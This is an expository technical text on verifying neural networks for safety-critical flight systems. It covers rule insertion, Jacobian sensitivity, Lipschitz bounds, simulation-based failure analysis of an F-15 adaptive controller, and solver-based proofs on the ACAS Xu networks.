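Rules can also be put into a network before training. Experts write down what they know as rules, reviewers check them, and a program converts them into the network's starting structure. Towell and Shavlik built their networks for DNA analysis this way. *Safety Lifecycle for Developing Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) later based a development process for safety-critical systems on this method.

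Kurd, Kelly and Austin (2007), in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, describe the stages of their W-shaped process, which moves between rules at the top and neural learning at the bottom, with translation in between.

1. Experts write initial rules, which may be incomplete, and analysts look for hazards in them.
2. A program inserts the rules into a network.
3. The network learns from data and may add neurons. Between rounds of training, analysts extract the rules, look for new hazards, and correct the rules or choose further training data.
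4. Experts review the refined rules. Analysts work out how far each rule may safely change, and the program puts the rules back with these limits built in.
5. The network goes on learning within the limits, but may no longer change its structure. This stage can continue in service.
6. Engineers can extract the current rules at any time.

This deals with the snapshot problem differently. Reviewers approve a range of permitted networks in advance, and later learning has to stay within it. This approach works only if the translation between rules and network is faithful in both directions, so Kurd and Kelly turned to networks that represent fuzzy rules directly. They applied one to jet engine control in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005).

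Elsarrar tried insertion with the DCS. The method places a starting neuron at the midpoints of a rule's intervals and stores the rule's conclusion with it. A sociologist supplied rules for the data on death rates in US counties. Under one rule, mortality is high where religious adherence is between 0 and 38.71 on the data's scale, violent crime between 3.29 and 21.52, occupied housing between 0 and 79.6% and the uninsured share between 17.7 and 38%. This rule's starting neuron is at (19.36, 12.41, 39.8, 27.85).

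The table compares networks that started from the expert's rules with networks that started from two random neurons. The random-start figures are those given earlier. As before, each figure is an average of five runs, and a county that no rule covers counts as a disagreement.

| Inputs | Network correct, random start | Network correct, inserted rules | Agreement with extracted rules, random start | Agreement with extracted rules, inserted rules |
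|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 65.2% | 71.2% | 89% | 90% |
| Economic and social | 67.2% | 71.0% | 92% | 93% |
| Economic and access | 63.6% | 70.8% | 93% | 94% |
| Social and access | 78.6% | 79.8% | 6% | 8% |
| Economic | 67.4% | 69.4% | 99% | 99% |
| Social | 67.2% | 67.8% | 99% | 99% |
| Access | 73.0% | 72.0% | 30% | 64% |

Accuracy rose in six of the seven groups, by as much as 7.2 points. Each test had about 765 counties, so the largest gains are probably not due to chance. But the expert's knowledge may not explain all of them, because the inserted rules also let the network start with more neurons, in sensible places. Runs that started from a few randomly chosen counties would have separated the two effects.

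The agreement columns matter more to a reviewer, and they hardly changed except for the access variables. For those variables, the extracted rules covered 65% of counties instead of 31%, while the network became slightly less accurate.

The Iris results are weaker evidence. The network's accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.7%, a difference of less than one flower per test, and the rules' accuracy rose from 90.2% to 94.2%. Elsarrar gives the second gain as 2.2%, but these figures make it 4 points. No botanist took part, and the inserted rules resembled ones extracted from earlier networks, so the new networks may have started with information that those networks had learned from the same 150 flowers.

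Inserting rules into a network also loses part of what the reviewers approved, because a rule's starting neuron records a position but not the rule's limits. For example, a county with religious adherence of 30, violent crime of 5, 70% of its housing occupied and 20% of adults uninsured is well inside the sociologist's rule for high mortality. But it is about 34 from that rule's neuron and only about 26 from the neuron for average mortality. A network that uses the nearest neuron's category would therefore call the county average, contradicting the expert's rule before training begins. The translation from rules to neurons also needs to be checked, since one coordinate of the average-mortality neuron is printed as 1.69, although the midpoint of the expert's interval is about 2.13.

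Training then moves the neurons further. Elsarrar's networks had no equivalent of the fifth stage in the York process, which keeps later learning within approved limits. Such limits are possible for a DCS that computes its output as a weighted sum of stored values, since none of the weights can exceed 1. If the software kept every stored correction between −0.0005 and 0.0005, and allowed each neuron at most seven neighbours, the output would stay within 0.004 of zero. Engineers could establish this limit without extracting any rules, and it would hold while the neurons kept moving.

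## Sensitivity as a derivative of the network

Sensitivity analysis measures the network directly, so it also works without rules. For one input $x$ and one output $y$, the sensitivity at a point is the change in $y$ divided by the small change in $x$ that causes it. As the change in $x$ shrinks, this becomes the derivative $dy/dx$. If the derivative is 3, raising the input by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03.

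A network with several inputs and outputs has one derivative for each pair. The Jacobian is the table of all of them at a point $x$, with a row for each output and a column for each input:

$$J(x)=\begin{pmatrix}\dfrac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1} & \cdots & \dfrac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_n}\\ \vdots & & \vdots\\ \dfrac{\partial y_m}{\partial x_1} & \cdots & \dfrac{\partial y_m}{\partial x_n}\end{pmatrix}$$

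It describes the network alone. To find out how the whole aircraft reacts to an error, engineers simulate the control system.

### Computing the Jacobian

The F-15's pre-trained network used tanh units. With one hidden layer, its output is $y=c+\sum_j u_j\tanh(z_j)$, where $z_j=b_j+\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i$ is the weighted sum that reaches hidden unit $j$.

A small change in $x_i$ changes $z_j$ at the rate $w_{ji}$. The slope of tanh at $z_j$ is $1-\tanh^2 z_j$, and the output picks up the result with weight $u_j$. Multiplying these and adding over the hidden units gives

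$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}=\sum_j u_j\,w_{ji}\,\bigl(1-\tanh^2 z_j\bigr)$$

This is exact, and it costs little extra because the network has already computed every $\tanh z_j$ to produce its output.

Take an invented network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a single hidden unit, $y=\tanh(3x_1+x_2-2)$.

| Point | Weighted sum | Output | Slope of tanh | $\partial y/\partial x_1$ | $\partial y/\partial x_2$ |
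|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 | 0.212 | 0.071 |

The unit's response is steepest at (0.5, 0.5). At (1, 1) the unit is saturated, meaning its output is close to the limit of 1 and hardly changes. The sensitivity differs by a factor of 14 between the two rows, even though the weights are the same.

### The method in the 2002 report

Johann Schumann of NASA Ames described the method in an appendix to the report by Mackall and colleagues. He warned that high sensitivity can easily make a safety-critical system unstable, or at least rough and bumpy, and gave three ways to use the Jacobian.

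- Overall sensitivity is the largest entry in the table, which gives engineers one number per point.
- Plots for chosen pairs show how strongly one output reacts to one or two inputs across the operating range.
- Adaptive sampling covers the flight envelope with test points and calculates the sensitivity at each. Where it is low, one point can stand for a larger area, so engineers need fewer tests.

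The largest entry can understate the effect of several inputs changing together. At (0.5, 0.5) it is 3, but if both inputs rise by 0.01, the output rises by 0.04. Summing the absolute values of the entries in a row gives the worst case, which is 4 here.

The main part of the report extends the check to the wind-tunnel data behind the network. Engineers were to look for gaps in the interpolated data and for unexpected jumps in the network's output between data points. They were also to examine the whole boundary of a region, or a sufficient sample of it, because checking only the corners and midpoints could miss a problem.

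Schumann demonstrated this on a function with two smooth areas and a sharp but continuous transition between them, such as might occur between subsonic and supersonic flight. A network with two inputs, eight hidden units and one output learned the function from 656 evenly spaced points. The network's sensitivity to one input was low over the smooth areas and high along the transition, which Schumann strongly advised analyzing closely.

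The plot correctly located the steep region, but the network's output should be steep there. A network that wrongly flattened the transition would have had lower sensitivity and looked safer. The demonstration includes no faulty network, so it doesn't show how well reviewers could distinguish a real jump in the aircraft's behavior from one introduced by training. To do that, they would have to compare the network's derivatives with slopes calculated from the data.

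### Scaling and condition numbers

The entries of a Jacobian depend on units. Suppose an output rises by 0.1 as the Mach number goes from 0 to 1, and also by 0.1 as altitude goes from 0 to 50,000 feet. The derivatives are 0.1 per unit of Mach number and 0.000002 per foot, so an engineer who looked only at the largest entry would overlook altitude. Rescaling altitude to run from 0 to 1 makes both derivatives 0.1.

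Bad scaling can also make training appear to succeed. Schumann trained a network on the flight control data with the training program's default settings, which stopped training when the sum of squared errors fell below 0.001. The program reported success after only 100 iterations, but the network had not yet learned the function. The target outputs were so small that the error fell below the threshold anyway.

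This happens easily with the report's sample training data, which include 15 values of one coefficient, all between −0.0071 and 0.0073. A network that always outputs zero has a summed squared error of about 0.0002 on these values, so it would pass. Its sensitivity would also be zero everywhere, so no smoothness check would find anything wrong with it. If engineers multiplied the target outputs by 100, the same useless network would have an error of about 2.2 and fail.

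A second check concerns the weights. Near the best set of weights the training error rises in every direction, but it may rise steeply in one direction and hardly at all in another. The condition number compares the two:

$$\kappa=\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. They give the strongest and weakest curvature of the error surface. If $\kappa$ is near 1, the surface curves about equally in all directions and training converges easily. If $\kappa$ is large, the surface is shaped like a long, narrow valley. A step long enough to make progress along the valley overshoots across it, so training may oscillate or diverge.

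In one of Schumann's examples, a single tanh unit, $y=u\tanh(wx)$, learns $y=x$. Because tanh is almost straight only near zero, $w$ must be small, and $u$ must be about $1/w$ to compensate. The remaining error is roughly $w^2x^3/3$. For inputs up to 1 and an allowed error of 0.001, this gives $w\approx 0.055$ and $u\approx 18$. For inputs up to 1,000 and the same error, $w$ is about 0.0000017 and $u$ about 577,000. These ranges are invented, but Schumann reports the same pattern for two ranges, with extremely slow training on the wider one. Raising $w$ by 1% and lowering $u$ by 1% moves along the valley and barely changes the output, while raising both by 1% changes it by about 2%.

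The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so calculating its eigenvalues takes a lot of computation for a large network. Schumann gives an estimate that takes less computation and never exceeds the true condition number, so a high estimate is a reliable warning, but a low one doesn't rule out a problem. The condition number is evidence about training and does not measure how the finished network's output changes with Mach number.

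### Why a value at one point guarantees nothing

Schumann made a stronger claim for adaptive sampling. If the network gives the right output at a test point and the learned function has no abrupt changes, engineers can "guarantee" that the network behaves correctly in an area around the point. This area is larger when the sensitivity is lower. But engineers use sensitivity analysis to look for abrupt changes, so the guarantee depends on a condition they are still trying to check.

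An invented network with one input and two hidden units shows the danger:

$$y=\tfrac12\tanh(200x-104)-\tfrac12\tanh(200x-106)$$

At both $x=0.50$ and $x=0.55$, the output is about 0.0003 and the sensitivity has a magnitude of about 0.13. At that rate, moving 0.025 from either point towards the other would change the output by only about 0.003, but the output at the midpoint, $x=0.525$, is 0.76.

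To rule out such a spike, engineers need a limit on the slope over the whole area. A Lipschitz bound $L$ provides one. If we measure the distance between two inputs by the largest change in any one coordinate, it guarantees that

$$|f(x)-f(z)|\le L\,\max_i|x_i-z_i|$$

For a network with one hidden tanh layer, a valid bound follows directly from the weights, because the slope of tanh never exceeds 1:

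$$L=\sum_j|u_j|\sum_i|w_{ji}|$$

This gives 4 for the earlier network with two inputs and 200 for the one with the spike. An engineer who saw 200 would know that two readings of 0.13 proved very little.

Engineers can use a bound to work out how many tests they need. Suppose that every input runs from 0 to 1, that $L=4$, and that the output may deviate by at most 0.05 from its value at the nearest test point. Every point in the input space must then be within $0.05/4=0.0125$ of a test point in each coordinate. Each test point covers a width of $2\times0.0125=0.025$ in each coordinate, so each input needs $1/0.025=40$ values, and a network with $d$ inputs needs $40^d$ test points.

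| Inputs | Test points | Time at 20 million evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64,000 | 0.003 seconds |
| 4 | 2.56 million | 0.13 seconds |
| 5 | 102 million | 5 seconds |
| 7 | about 164 billion | 2.3 hours |
| 10 | about $10^{16}$ | 17 years |

The speed is Radoslaw Zakrzewski's estimate for a 2 GHz computer, from *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (2004). The F-15's pre-trained sub-networks had three to five inputs, so a complete grid was practical if their bounds were near 4. A bound of 40 would require 400 points per input, and a five-input network would take about six days to check.

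Even a complete grid shows only that the network's output stays close to the tested values. The correct output may change between test points while the network's stays the same. If $\varphi$ is the function the network should reproduce, $z$ is the nearest test point and $r$ is the largest distance to it, then

$$|f(x)-\varphi(x)|\le|f(z)-\varphi(z)|+(L_f+L_\varphi)\,r$$

Engineers therefore need a bound for each function. If both bounds are 4, the grid needs 80 points per input, for a total of 41 million points with four inputs and about 21 trillion with seven.

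None of this works for a DCS whose output jumps at the borders between cells, since no finite $L$ can cover a jump.

### Derivative bounds for small avionics networks

Zakrzewski had already turned this reasoning into a complete procedure in a patent filed in 1999, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*. Zakrzewski worked on fuel systems for the aerospace supplier Goodrich in Vermont, and the patent's example was a network that estimates the fuel in an aircraft's tank and would replace a large lookup table.

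Zakrzewski argued that neural networks seem unpredictable because people confuse training with operation. Training can be unpredictable, but a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. If the authorities can certify the table, and engineers can prove that the network stays close to it, then certifying the network should be no harder, and nobody has to understand the weights or how training produced them.

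The procedure has five steps.

1. Set a lower and an upper limit for each input, and make the software clip any value outside them.
2. Divide the resulting box into cells, and run both the network and the table at every corner.
3. Calculate from the weights how fast the network's output and its derivatives can change. Do the same for the table from its entries.
4. Combine these rates with the values at the corners to limit the output and the error within each cell.
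5. Take the worst limits over all the cells. If they are too wide, repeat with smaller cells.

Step 4 is easy to picture with one input. Suppose the network outputs 0.50 at one test point and 0.54 at the next, 0.025 away, and $L=4$. The possible outputs spread out from each point in a cone, and the network's curve has to stay inside both cones. Between the two points, the output must therefore stay between 0.47 and 0.57.

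The patent also describes tighter bounds for individual cells. In a small cell, most hidden units are far from their steepest slope, so the global bound is higher than necessary. In the cell of the earlier two-input network where both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, the weighted sum runs from 1.6 to 2, the slope of tanh is at most 0.15, and the bound falls from 4 to 0.60. One test point in the middle of the cell then limits the deviation to 0.03, whereas engineers using the global bound would need 16 points to limit it to 0.05. This achieves what Schumann wanted from adaptive sampling, but with a slope bound that holds throughout the cell.

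A second version of the method handles networks that estimate fuel mass from noisy sensors. It multiplies the largest possible noise by the network's Lipschitz bound and adds the result to the error.

The proof is only as reliable as the table or simulation behind it. Zakrzewski points out that the network will be inaccurate if an inaccurate simulation generates its training and test data. The method would therefore have missed the F-15's nozzle mistake, which was in the aerodynamic data.

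*Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) presented the approach as a way to check networks that replace large tables. *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) extended it to networks whose units compute polynomials. The paper reported that the methods formed the basis of a software tool, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was qualifying for use in verifying flight control networks. Qualification would have let engineers use the tool's results as evidence, but each network would still have needed its own approval.

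NASA paid for at least part of this work, through a different centre from the two behind the 2002 report. NASA Langley's *Past Program Sponsors* lists a project under NASA's Aviation Safety Program by Goodrich and Barron Associates, the Virginia company where Hull and Ward worked. The project aimed to develop methods for certifying networks that do not adapt, for use in military and commercial aircraft. The entry cites the 2002 paper but does not mention the 1999 patent, which belonged to the equipment maker Simmonds Precision Products, so industry probably paid for the earlier work.

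### The cost of more inputs

By 2004 Zakrzewski was looking for an alternative to the grid. With 20 intervals per input, five inputs require 4.08 million test points, and ten require $1.67\times10^{13}$, which would take just under ten days to test. Twenty inputs would take over 400 billion years. Networks that use past values of their inputs can quickly reach this many inputs, because each past value counts as another input.

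*Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (Zakrzewski, 2004) proposed testing random inputs instead. The required number of samples is calculated the same way as for tests of agreement between rules and a network, and it does not depend on how many inputs the network has. If about 13.8 billion samples all pass, the failure rate is below one in a billion with 99.9999% confidence. At 20 million evaluations a second, the test takes less than 12 minutes.

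But random tests can miss a narrow spike, just as they can miss a narrow gap between rules. If the spike covers 1% of the range of each of seven inputs, it fills $10^{-14}$ of the space, and 13.8 billion random samples have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of hitting it. The grid would take longer, but with a valid Lipschitz bound it could not miss the spike.

### Lipschitz bounds in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers worked on larger networks, where the main difficulty is finding a bound that is low enough to be useful. Finding the lowest valid bound is NP-hard. The simplest substitute is to calculate the most that each layer can magnify a change and multiply the results.

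Multiplying the layers' bounds overestimates the sensitivity of the small ReLU network from the discussion of linear regions, whose output is $h_1-2h_2$. Its first layer can at most double a change in the inputs and its second can at most triple it, so the product is 6. But the network has only four linear formulas, and the steepest of them, $2y-2x$ and $3y-x-1$, magnify a change by at most 4. Using 6 instead of 4 multiplies the number of grid points by 5 for four inputs and by 17 for seven. The excess compounds in deep networks, where ten overestimates of this size in a row would make the bound 58 times too high.

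*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes a trade-off between tightness, speed and the size of network a method can handle.

| Method | Proved bound? | Tightness and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer bounds | Yes | Very cheap, often loose |
| CLEVER, which estimates the steepest slope from a sample | No | Often close, works on large networks |
| LipSDP, which solves one large optimization problem | Yes | Much tighter, expensive |
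| LipMIP, which searches the possible slopes exactly | Yes | Exact for ReLU networks in a bounded region, also expensive |

CLEVER has the same weakness as Schumann's point sensitivities, because nothing guarantees that its sample includes the spike.

LipSDP uses the fact that the slope of a tanh or ReLU unit always lies between 0 and 1. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a restricted form of LipSDP because other researchers had found counterexamples to a more general version that had a published proof. The restricted form still gives tighter bounds than the product of the layers.

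LipSDP becomes impractical as networks get deeper. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) state that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of layers. They split the problem into smaller ones solved layer by layer, so that computation grows only in proportion to depth. In their experiments, this was several orders of magnitude faster than the usual approach. Each small problem still grows with the widths of neighbouring layers, so very wide networks remain difficult. A faster variant replaces the small problems with formulas but gives a somewhat looser bound.

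No single network size marks the point where certified bounds stop working. Depth is no longer the main obstacle for ordinary feedforward networks, the kind Xu and Sivaranjani study, but an exact bound still takes far more computation than an approximate one. The F-15's pre-trained sub-networks, with one or two hidden layers, would be an easy case for current methods.

Xu and Sivaranjani's bounds, like Zakrzewski's bounds for single cells, account for which slopes the units can reach near a given input. They are significantly tighter than bounds for the whole input space. In a small enough region, they come close to the size of the Jacobian at the region's centre, so engineers lose almost nothing by using a proved bound there instead of a measured sensitivity.

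The method can also bound the effect of chosen inputs on chosen outputs. For a flight network, engineers could prove a limit on how fast one pitching-moment derivative changes with Mach number in each part of the envelope, which they could only estimate from Schumann's plots. They would still need trusted values at the test points to know whether the network's output was right, unless they used a solver to prove directly that the network meets a requirement.

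## Sensitivity of the whole control system, measured by simulation

Engineers also simulate the network, the controller and the aircraft together, because a proved limit on the network's slope is not enough to tell whether the aircraft will stay under control. A group at NASA Ames did this with a model of the F-15's adaptive controller and found a serious fault in the network code.

### Slopes at a point and effects over a range

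The Jacobian measures local sensitivity, meaning the effect of small input changes around one point. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once, over their whole ranges, to find which ones most affect the outcome. In a simulated aircraft, these inputs can include control gains, mass or wind as well as a network's input signals.

Many analysts still change one input at a time. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, found this in their own field, investment analysis, and point out that the practice misses every joint effect. A small invented function shows the problem:

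$$y=(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5)$$

Both inputs run from 0 to 1. At the centre, both derivatives are zero, and moving only one input leaves $y$ at zero, however far it moves. But if both inputs go to 1, $y$ rises to 0.25. Sobol' indices, a common global measure, divide the variance of the output. Here each input's first-order index, its share of that variance when acting alone, is 0, while its total index, which includes joint effects, is 1.

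### Monte Carlo filtering

Engineers who test a flight controller often care less about variance than about which settings make it fail. Monte Carlo filtering is a way to look for those settings. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) traces the idea back at least to Spear and Hornberger's environmental research in 1980. The method has three steps.

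1. Choose a range for every input, and draw many random combinations.
2. Simulate each combination and label the run a pass or a failure.
3. For each input, compare its values in the failed runs with its values in the passed runs.

If the two sets of values differ clearly, the input matters. The usual measure is the Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$d=\max_x\,\bigl|F_{\text{fail}}(x)-F_{\text{pass}}(x)\bigr|$$

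In *Factor Mapping and Metamodelling*, Ratto, Pagano and Young (2007) used a model that passes when $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1, with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of passed runs with $x_1$ below $x$ is $x^2$, and the share of failed runs is $2x-x^2$. The gap between these shares is $2x(1-x)$, which has a maximum of 0.5. They also varied two control gains of a simulated chemical reactor and checked whether it was stable. The largest gap between the stable and unstable runs was 0.84 for one gain and 0.19 for the other, so stability depended mainly on the first.

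A small gap does not prove that an input is harmless. Suppose a run fails whenever the invented function above is positive. Then the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each spread evenly in both the failed and the passed runs. Both statistics are zero, although the two inputs together decide every result. Ratto and colleagues warn about such cases and about a shortage of data, since in models with more than 20 inputs, barely 5% of the runs may show the behaviour the analyst is looking for.

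### Treatment learning

A treatment learner searches the labelled runs for a combination of input ranges that makes a chosen outcome much more likely. It expresses that combination as a short interval rule, called a treatment. Unlike the rules extracted from the DCS, which describe what a network computes, a treatment describes the conditions under which the whole simulated system tends to fail or succeed.

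The Ames group used a learner called TAR3, which Gay, Menzies and colleagues (2010) explain in *Automatically finding the control variables for complex system behavior*.

1. Give each kind of outcome a score, with the highest for the one of interest. To look for causes of failure, score failures highest.
2. Divide each input's range into bins, and calculate how much each bin raises the average score.
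3. Combine bins at random into rules with up to four inputs, favouring the bins that did well alone.
4. Discard any rule that contains too small a share of the runs of interest, usually less than 20%.
5. Rank the rest by lift, and stop when new rules bring no improvement.

Lift is the average score of the runs that fit the rule, divided by the average score of all runs:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{\sum_c U_c f_c}{\sum_c U_c F_c}$$

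Here $U_c$ is the score of outcome $c$, $f_c$ is its share among the runs that fit the rule, and $F_c$ is its share among all runs.

Gundy-Burlet, Schumann and colleagues, in *Parametric Analysis of ANTARES Re-entry Guidance Algorithms Using Advanced Test Generation*, applied TAR3 to simulated returns of the Orion space capsule. They labelled the quarter of runs that landed closest to the target "best". A rule that restricted only two of 24 inputs raised the share of best runs from 25% to 82%. If a best run scores 2 and any other run 1, the lift is

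$$\frac{2(0.82)+0.18}{2(0.25)+0.75}\approx 1.46$$

which is the value they published.

TAR3's rules are boxes, with the same weakness as the boxes drawn around Voronoi cells. When the group plotted the two inputs, the good landings formed a diagonal band, and the box had missed much of it. They defended the tool because it had shown them which two of the 24 inputs to plot, out of 276 possible pairs.

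### The failures in the F-15 model

Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010), in *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, tested a model made in Simulink, a program for building control systems from block diagrams. Researchers had used the model in 2001 to understand neural networks. Its networks learned in flight to correct the commands of a conventional PID controller, which responds to an error's size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The model did not use a DCS to store derivatives. The group planted no faults in the model and did not know whether it had any.

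They varied 11 settings: eight in the PID controller and three that set how fast the networks learned. With five bins for each setting, there are $5^{11}$, or about 49 million, combinations. They instead generated 487 test cases that together covered every combination of bins for any three settings. The program picked a random value within each bin, so the tests could still miss a fault confined to part of a bin.

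Each run simulated ten seconds of flight in steps of 0.005 seconds, while the pilot's controls moved back and forth in all three axes at once. The group had no requirements document, so it had to make up its own checks. Some were very loose. One flagged height changes of more than 1,000 feet between steps, a speed of 200,000 feet per second. Others set limits on rotation rates, such as 200 degrees per second in roll, and one flagged outputs that were infinite or "not a number" (NaN), the marker a computer returns for undefined arithmetic such as zero divided by zero.

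Slightly more than half of the runs failed, producing NaNs. TAR3 could combine up to four settings in a rule, but it found only one setting that mattered by itself, a roll gain in the PID controller. The gain's normal value was 0.5, and the tests varied it from 0.1 to 0.6. Fewer than 10% of the runs succeeded when the gain was between 0.54 and 0.60.

Outside the range from 0.54 to 0.60, failures were almost as common as successes. No range of the gain was safe, and neither was its normal value of 0.5. If the test cases were spread evenly, about 58 of the 487 fell between 0.54 and 0.60, and these would account for only about a fifth of all the failures. If an engineer had kept the gain below 0.54, nearly half of the remaining runs would still have failed.

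### Tracing the fault

The group also tried to search the states of the whole simulation with a model checker, but it ran out of memory on the first pass, while the networks were learning. When they then removed the networks and repeated the 487 tests with the PID controller alone, no run produced a NaN.

The NaNs therefore depended on the networks, and TAR3's rule pointed to roll. The group recorded the roll network's inputs and outputs, and found a time step when all the inputs were ordinary numbers but one output was NaN. They gave the model checker those inputs and only the roll network's code, which was small enough to check. The resulting trace led to a line that passed a value to an exponential function without checking its size. When the group limited the value, the NaNs disappeared.

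An invented example shows how such a line can fail. A programmer might write an S-shaped curve as

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{e^z}{1+e^z}$$

At $z=700$ a computer using ordinary 64-bit numbers correctly gets 1. At $z=710$ the exponential is too large to store, so the computer divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN. Any sum that includes the NaN is also NaN, and the feedback loop carries it into the rest of the simulation. A higher roll gain probably made this more likely, because the PID output feeds the networks and a larger gain can make their inputs larger.

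Local sensitivity would not reveal the failure in this example. At $z=700$ the slope is practically zero, so a plot of the Jacobian would show one of the smoothest parts of the curve right next to the failure. Rules derived algebraically from the formula would also miss it, because the formula is correct and only the computer's arithmetic fails.

### How much the rule contributed

TAR3's rule helped to locate a fault without anyone describing what the networks had learned or examining their weights. But the rule identified a setting in the PID controller, and the fault was elsewhere. An engineer who took the rule as an explanation would have adjusted the gain and left the faulty line in place. The group needed the test without networks to see that the networks were involved, and the model checker to find the cause. Thompson and colleagues write that another technique was needed after the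 filtering.

The rule may also have saved little work here, because engineers could have recorded the outputs of every network in the model and looked for the one that produced the first NaN. A short rule is more useful in a system with hundreds of components.

The fault was in ordinary program code, and a careful reviewer might have caught it by reading the code. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method can find a network that has learned the wrong thing. Such a network would make the aircraft fly poorly rather than produce a NaN, and engineers would need requirements to recognise the problem. Without requirements, the group could not tell whether the missing limit was a mistake in the design or in the programming.

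The result also does not show that the F-15 was in danger. The model was research code, and the aircraft had further protection. In a presentation on NASA's test aircraft, Bosworth describes an adaptive algorithm that ran on a separate processor, with adjustable limits on the weights and a "floating limiter" on the signals it sent to the controller. A limiter may not stop a NaN, depending on how it is written. A NaN is neither above nor below any number, so a line of code that replaces values above a maximum lets it through.

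Thompson and colleagues say that simulation cannot guarantee safety. Even if all 487 cases had passed and had been independent random samples, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 160, at 95% confidence. The tests also used only one pattern of pilot commands, and the group varied the controller's settings rather than damage to the aircraft, which the system was meant to handle.

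### Other NASA vehicles

The same group's work had more effect on a vehicle that flew. *Parametric Analysis of a Hover Test Vehicle Using Advanced Test Generation*, by Gundy-Burlet, Schumann and colleagues, studied a small prototype lander that hovered on compressed gas. Of 1,000 simulated flights, 656 met every requirement. The vehicle strayed more than 3 metres from its target in 258 flights, landed too fast vertically in 167, and landed too fast horizontally in 49. Some flights failed in more than one way.

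TAR3 linked the failures to a combination of four inputs: the vehicle's mass, a sideways offset in its centre of gravity, one of its inertia values and its initial tilt. The engineers restricted the initial tilt on the day of flight and reduced the tank pressure, which lowered the mass and the offset. The free flights succeeded. However, nobody flew the vehicle without these precautions, and about two thirds of the simulated flights had succeeded anyway, so the free flights are weak evidence for TAR3's rule.

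Gay and colleagues measured how many failures such rules capture. One of their data sets held 1,000 simulated launch aborts described by 249 variables. When they used TAR3 to find rules for failures of any kind, the median rule covered 23% of those failures. For excessive sideslip alone, the median rule covered 36%, and almost every run that fitted it was a failure. The rules still missed most of the failures, as they seem to have done on the F-15 model.

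A later tool for Orion relied less on TAR3. In *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Orion GNC*, Pressburger, Hoelscher and colleagues used TAR3 mostly to confirm what other measures had found among hundreds of inputs. By then the guidance software had matured and few simulated flights failed, so there were few failures to learn from. The team tightened the requirements until 10% to 30% of the runs failed, and assumed that whatever caused those failures would also cause violations of the real requirements. They report that this assumption did not always hold.

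## Proving a requirement on the network itself

Direct verification checks the network itself, without translating it into rules first. Engineers write a requirement as a statement about the network's inputs and outputs, and a program called a solver searches for a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the requirement. If the solver proves that there is none, the network meets the requirement throughout the stated range. Thrun's validity intervals and Zakrzewski's derivative bounds were early versions of this idea.

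### Bounds and case splits

Once the solver has fixed which ReLU neurons are active (have a positive weighted sum) and which are inactive, it can use linear programming to check whether the network meets the requirement for that combination. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ combinations of states, so the solver has to avoid trying them all.

The two-neuron network from the discussion of linear regions is an example. Its neurons are $h_1=\max(0,\,x+y-1)$ and $h_2=\max(0,\,x-y)$, and its output is $h_1-2h_2$. Suppose the output must never exceed 0.7 when $x$ is between 0.6 and 1 and $y$ is between 0 and 0.8.

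1. The solver first passes the input limits through the layers. The sum $x+y-1$ is at most 0.8, so $h_1\le 0.8$. Since $h_2$ is never negative, the output is at most 0.8. That bound is too high to prove the requirement.
2. The solver then splits on $h_2$. If $h_2$ is inactive, $x\le y$, so $x$ cannot exceed 0.8 either. This lowers the bound on $h_1$, and on the output, to 0.6.
3. If $h_2$ is active, $x>y$, and the solver splits on $h_1$. With $h_1$ inactive, the output is $-2(x-y)$, which is negative. With $h_1$ active, it is $3y-x-1$. This is less than $2y-1$, and so less than 0.6.

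No case allows an output above 0.7, so the requirement holds. The first bound was too loose because it used a separate range for each neuron, as Thrun's method does. The solver needed three cases instead of four because step 2 did not require separate cases for $h_1$ being active and inactive.

If the limit had been 0.5, step 2 would have produced a counterexample at $x=y=0.8$, where the output is 0.6. An engineer can confirm that by running the network once.

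In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver that postpones these splits. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. After splits on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others. Some networks may still take impractically long. On eight simple test questions, however, Reluplex needed at most 93 seconds each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered only three within four hours.

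### The ACAS Xu networks

The main test case was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics. A prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that need less than 3 MB, much as the F-15's pre-trained network had replaced aerodynamic tables.

Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

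Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
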